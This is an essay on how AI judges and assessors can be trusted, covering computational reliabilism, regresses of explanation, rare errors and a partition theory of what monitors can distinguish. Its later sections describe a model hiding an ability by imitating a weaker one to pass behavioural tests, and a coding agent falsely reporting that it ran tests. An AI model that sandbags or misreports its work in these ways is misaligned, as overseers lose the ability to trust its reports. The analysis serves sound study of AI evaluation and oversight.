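Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and contrasts two kinds of justification. With transparency, a person is justified because someone has shown how the program got from input to output. With computational reliabilism, the justification comes from outside the program, through three types of *reliability indicator*:

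- Technical performance, such as error rates, verification and tolerance of changed conditions.
- Scientific practice, which includes whether the program puts sound concepts and theories to work.
- Social checks, such as clinical trials, replication and debate among people who know the field.

Durán compares this with trust in a microscope. People trust a microscope because its makers used the laws of optics, its users know how to use it, and other scientists can accept or reject the users' findings.

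A notorious face classifier shows why a good score is not enough to justify believing a system's outputs. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate "criminals" from "non-criminals", and reported an accuracy of about 95%. When they retrained it with random labels, accuracy fell to 48%, so the network had evidently found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still denies that its outputs justify believing anyone to be a criminal, because no theory of crime connects it to the shape of a face. Durán also thinks transparency wouldn't help, because it is circular to justify an output by appealing to the functions that produced it.

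Durán is right to reject the classifier, but the example doesn't show that outcome assessment fails. The test measured the wrong outcome. Its "criminals" were people whom the police wanted or a court had convicted, so it measured how well the network recognised photographs from that group. The example also suggests that computational reliabilism needs some explanation, because a critic who objects that the network uses only facial features already has a rough account of how it works.

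Julian Newman argued in 2015 that opacity is an avoidable symptom of poor software engineering, because well-designed programs have separate modules in which people can find and correct errors. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also hides details on purpose. Newman's argument is stronger for simulations than for neural networks, whose inner workings come from training rather than a programmer's design.

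It is harder to say where the evidence that an AI assessor is reliable will come from. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, apply the theory to people who make predictions with an AI system's help. They treat past success as only one indicator of reliability among several, partly because measuring accuracy requires the true answers, which are not available when someone has to decide. If an assessor judges work that nobody else can judge, the true answers may never be known. Its reliability then has to be judged by the other indicators, and if AI systems supply those too, the assessment is circular again.

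### The regress of explanations

Critics who worry about a regress of assessors often recommend explanation instead. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that explanation also leads to a regress. Suppose an opaque program classifies skin cancers, and a second program produces a heatmap of the features that led to a diagnosis of melanoma. The doctor believes she knows how the classifier works, but the second program may have ignored an important variable or grouped things misleadingly, and it may be as opaque as the first. She needs a reason to trust the second program before she can rely on its account, just as she did with the classifier.

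The circularity argument is strongest for automated interpretability, where one model writes the explanation and another grades it. It is weaker when the explanation is simple enough to check by hand. Rudin's five-line scorecard is both the model and its explanation, so people don't need another model to explain it or to check the explanation.

A doctor can also test an explanation that she can't inspect. If the heatmap implies that the colour of a mole decided the diagnosis, she can change the colour in the image and see whether the diagnosis changes. This applies outcome assessment to an explanation. Durán and Jongsma need a similar check, since someone has to trust the tests and experts that make an algorithm count as reliable. The regress is therefore no reason to prefer reliability to explanation in general. Either can be well supported if people can test it without relying on another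 system with the same weaknesses.

### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys, whose definition of opacity started much of this debate, came to think that reliabilism was the wrong theory for neural networks. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) describes an objection he made in a 2020 talk. A success rate reflects how many errors a program makes, but not how bad they are. One egregious misidentification barely changes the success rate of a face-recognition program with an excellent record, but Humphreys thought it could be enough reason to stop calling the program reliable.

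Durán discusses two real cases. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost about 37 seconds after launch because its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, tried to store a number too large for the space allotted to it. NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, flagged a woman called Kathryn because prescriptions for her pets were listed under her name.

Durán's reply is different for each source of error:

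- A random fault may be bad luck. If the program repeats the error when someone runs it again under similar conditions, the fault is probably systematic.
- A change in conditions, such as people wearing masks in front of a face-recognition camera, is a reason to suspend trust until the old conditions return or someone adapts the program.
- If trust rested on the wrong indicator, people must drop it once they have a better one that undermines the original belief.
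- If nobody thought of the relevant indicator, as with Kathryn's pets, doctors and the wider scientific community have to catch the error through scrutiny and debate.

Durán admits these conditions probably won't cover every case and calls the reliance on community scrutiny a partial return to a human-centred theory of knowledge. But Durán thinks Humphreys asks too much, since every source makes some errors and one error shouldn't always cancel a good record.

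The test for bad luck doesn't suit language models, which can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice at random in one conversation out of 1,000. Running the same conversation again will almost never repeat the error, so the test would count the error as bad luck. Yet it would happen about 1,000 times in a million conversations. It would be better to treat serious errors as a separate category with its own rate, but confirming that the rate is low requires many checks. To be 95% confident that serious errors occur in fewer than one answer in 10,000, someone would have to check about 30,000 answers and find no serious errors. An AI judge could do this cheaply, but not if it had the same weakness that caused the errors.

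The Ariane software would have failed on every flight with the same trajectory, so the failure was not a matter of chance. Its good record came from a different rocket. This supports a point by the philosopher Stefan Buijsman, whom Durán cites, that a claim of reliability means little until someone specifies the range of cases over which to measure it. An explanation can also add to a record of success. Someone who had read the code and knew the new rocket's speed could have predicted the failure without a single flight. An explanation is most valuable for errors that are too rare or too new to have appeared in the record.

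### An assessor can certify only distinctions it can draw

Reliabilism describes when to trust an assessor, but not what an assessor with limited abilities can establish. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) addresses this with a partition theory of evaluation. A *partition* divides all possible inputs into groups, where two inputs share a group if the assessor cannot tell them apart.

The basic lemma is that an assessor must give the same verdict on every input in a group. By definition, the assessor perceives any two inputs *s* and *t* from one group as the same thing. It performs the same calculation on what it perceives each time, so it reaches the same verdict on both. In symbols, if *P*(*s*) = *P*(*t*), then *g*(*P*(*s*)) = *g*(*P*(*t*)), where *P* is the assessor's perception and *g* is the calculation.

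Mahran illustrates the theory with worked solutions to a problem. Four are enough to show the idea. Each has either valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer of either 3 or 8.

| Solution | Perceived by a judge that reads only the answer | Perceived by a judge that reads only the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Valid reasoning, answer 3 | 3 | Valid |
| Flawed reasoning, answer 3 | 3 | Flawed |
| Valid reasoning, answer 8 | 8 | Valid |
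| Flawed reasoning, answer 8 | 8 | Flawed |

The judge that reads only the answer must treat the two solutions ending in 3 alike, however long and careful its rubric. Adding a second copy of that judge doesn't help tell them apart. The judge that reads only the reasoning discriminates no better, since it can't tell 3 from 8, but the two judges together can distinguish all four solutions. From this, Mahran derives the general rule that an extra monitor adds discrimination only if it separates some pair of inputs that the existing monitors all confuse. The rule does not cover the benefit of averaging out random mistakes, which even similar judges can provide.

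The theory also implies a limit on what an assessor can learn about another system. Suppose the judge that reads only answers sends a system each solution and asks for one that looks the same to the judge. A system that misreads 8 as 3 will give the same reply to both answers, so it will fail on one of them. A system that reads the reasoning perfectly can hide that ability by always returning a valid solution with the right answer. It then behaves exactly like a system that can't read the reasoning at all, and both pass.

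Passing therefore shows that a system can make the distinctions the judge makes, but it cannot rule out that the system can make others. Mahran concludes that behavioural tests alone cannot prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability unless the tester assumes the model is cooperating. More intensive testing doesn't remove this limit.

These results rest on several assumptions:

- A system's reply depends on an input only through what the system perceives, and the system remembers nothing from earlier tests. Any random element in its reply counts as part of the input.
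- The groups have sharp edges, whereas real systems tell some things apart better than others.
- A tester is certain to expose a confusion only by trying both of the inputs that the system confuses, and nobody can try every input.
- A system that could in principle imitate a weaker one may not know how to, or may never try.

A system can also tell inputs apart without judging them well. For example, a program that copies its input distinguishes all its inputs but doesn't understand them.

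The lemma is close to a truism, but it is useful because it directs attention to what the assessor can distinguish as well as how difficult the test is. Mahran's account of the regress is more debatable. Mahran argues that people would need a sharper assessor to certify that the first one draws fine enough distinctions, and that nobody has certified the sharper assessor either, so the regress is "ungrounded". This would be a serious problem for anyone who wanted a guarantee covering every possible distinction.

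Most uses of an AI judge require far less than a superior judge above it. A judge that cannot tell a working program from a broken one by reading the code can run both programs. Mahran allows the assessor to include its tools, so the ability to run code makes it better at telling the programs apart. A person can also see a program crash without understanding it better than the AI that wrote it.

### Whether human judgement is just as circular

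A defender of AI assessors could reply that people have always checked other people, so AI is no worse, and this is partly true. If Alston is right, nobody can justify trusting perception or reasoning as a whole without using them. Human experts also share mistakes, as when mathematicians accepted a faulty argument in the classification of finite simple groups. The calculation of what approval is worth applies equally to a second opinion from a doctor who trained at the same hospital as the first.

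Perception is a basic source, but that doesn't make every human skill one. A biopsy can show whether a radiologist or an AI system read a scan correctly. For particular skills like this, both people and AI systems should be tested. The reply is a fair objection to accepting human verdicts without a test, but it doesn't justify accepting an AI's verdicts without one.

Trust in AI also depends more on trust in human judgment than the other way around. Every test of an AI system ends with a person reading a result and reasoning about it, so anyone who trusts the AI because of such a test is also trusting human perception and reasoning. But a person can doubt the AI without doubting their own perception.

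Alston's defence of circular arguments also applied only where people had no strong reason for doubt. Researchers have given people several such reasons to doubt AI judges by measuring their leniency, self-preference and shared errors. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, once you have a reason to think a source unreliable, you cannot remove the doubt by consulting it again. The same applies to human raters who change their minds from one week to the next, so restoring trust in either kind of judge requires evidence from another source.

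### Checks that end the regress in practice

A check can end the regress if people already have good reason to trust it and it could have gone against the assessor. Several kinds meet this standard, but each works only in some cases:

| Outside check | Why it can contradict the assessor | Where it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| A measured result, such as a repaid loan | The result doesn't depend on the assessor's opinion | Some results arrive late or never |
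| A formal proof check | A small program applies fixed rules | Few tasks have a precise definition of success |
| Expert labels | Experts tend to make different mistakes from the AI | Experts disagree, and some outputs are too hard for them |
| Planted faults | Researchers know the right answer because they put it there | Faults that arise naturally may look different |
| A log that the judged system cannot alter | The system cannot make the log fit its story | The log contains only what someone chose to record |

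All of these checks can fail. Proof-checking programs have contained bugs, and specialists have written wrong answers to their own physics problems. The checks still end the regress because the doubts that remain are smaller than the original doubt about the AI and have different causes. Combining checks with different weaknesses reduces the doubt further.

An explanation belongs on this list if it shows why an answer or accusation is correct and a person can follow it. Examples include a physics derivation and a transcript passage that an auditing agent cites.

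An account of how a system reached its answer is less dependable, especially when it comes from the system itself. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought it ridiculous to test a man's honesty by asking him whether he is honest, since he will say yes either way. Mahran similarly argues that if a model already controls a stream of text, asking it to explain itself in that text adds no independent information.

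Such an account can still be useful as a claim to test. Mahran proves that if a model controls one source of evidence but can't influence the others, and the assessor checks whether they all agree, the model can use its source to hide only what every other source misses. For example, if a coding agent reports that it ran the tests, but a log it doesn't control contains no such run, the assessor can tell that the report is false. Tools that read a model's activations can also provide an independent source, to the extent that the model can't shape those activations. But a tool that finds no sign of a fault rules the fault out only if the tool loses none of the information in the activations.

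Some outputs have no outside check, such as a long-term plan that no expert can evaluate and whose results will take decades to appear. A second AI can approve the plan and a third can approve that verdict, but nobody could find out how often these assessors approve bad plans. If a plan had an 80% chance of being good beforehand, their approval might raise that chance to 97% or leave it at 80%, and people would have no way to tell which.
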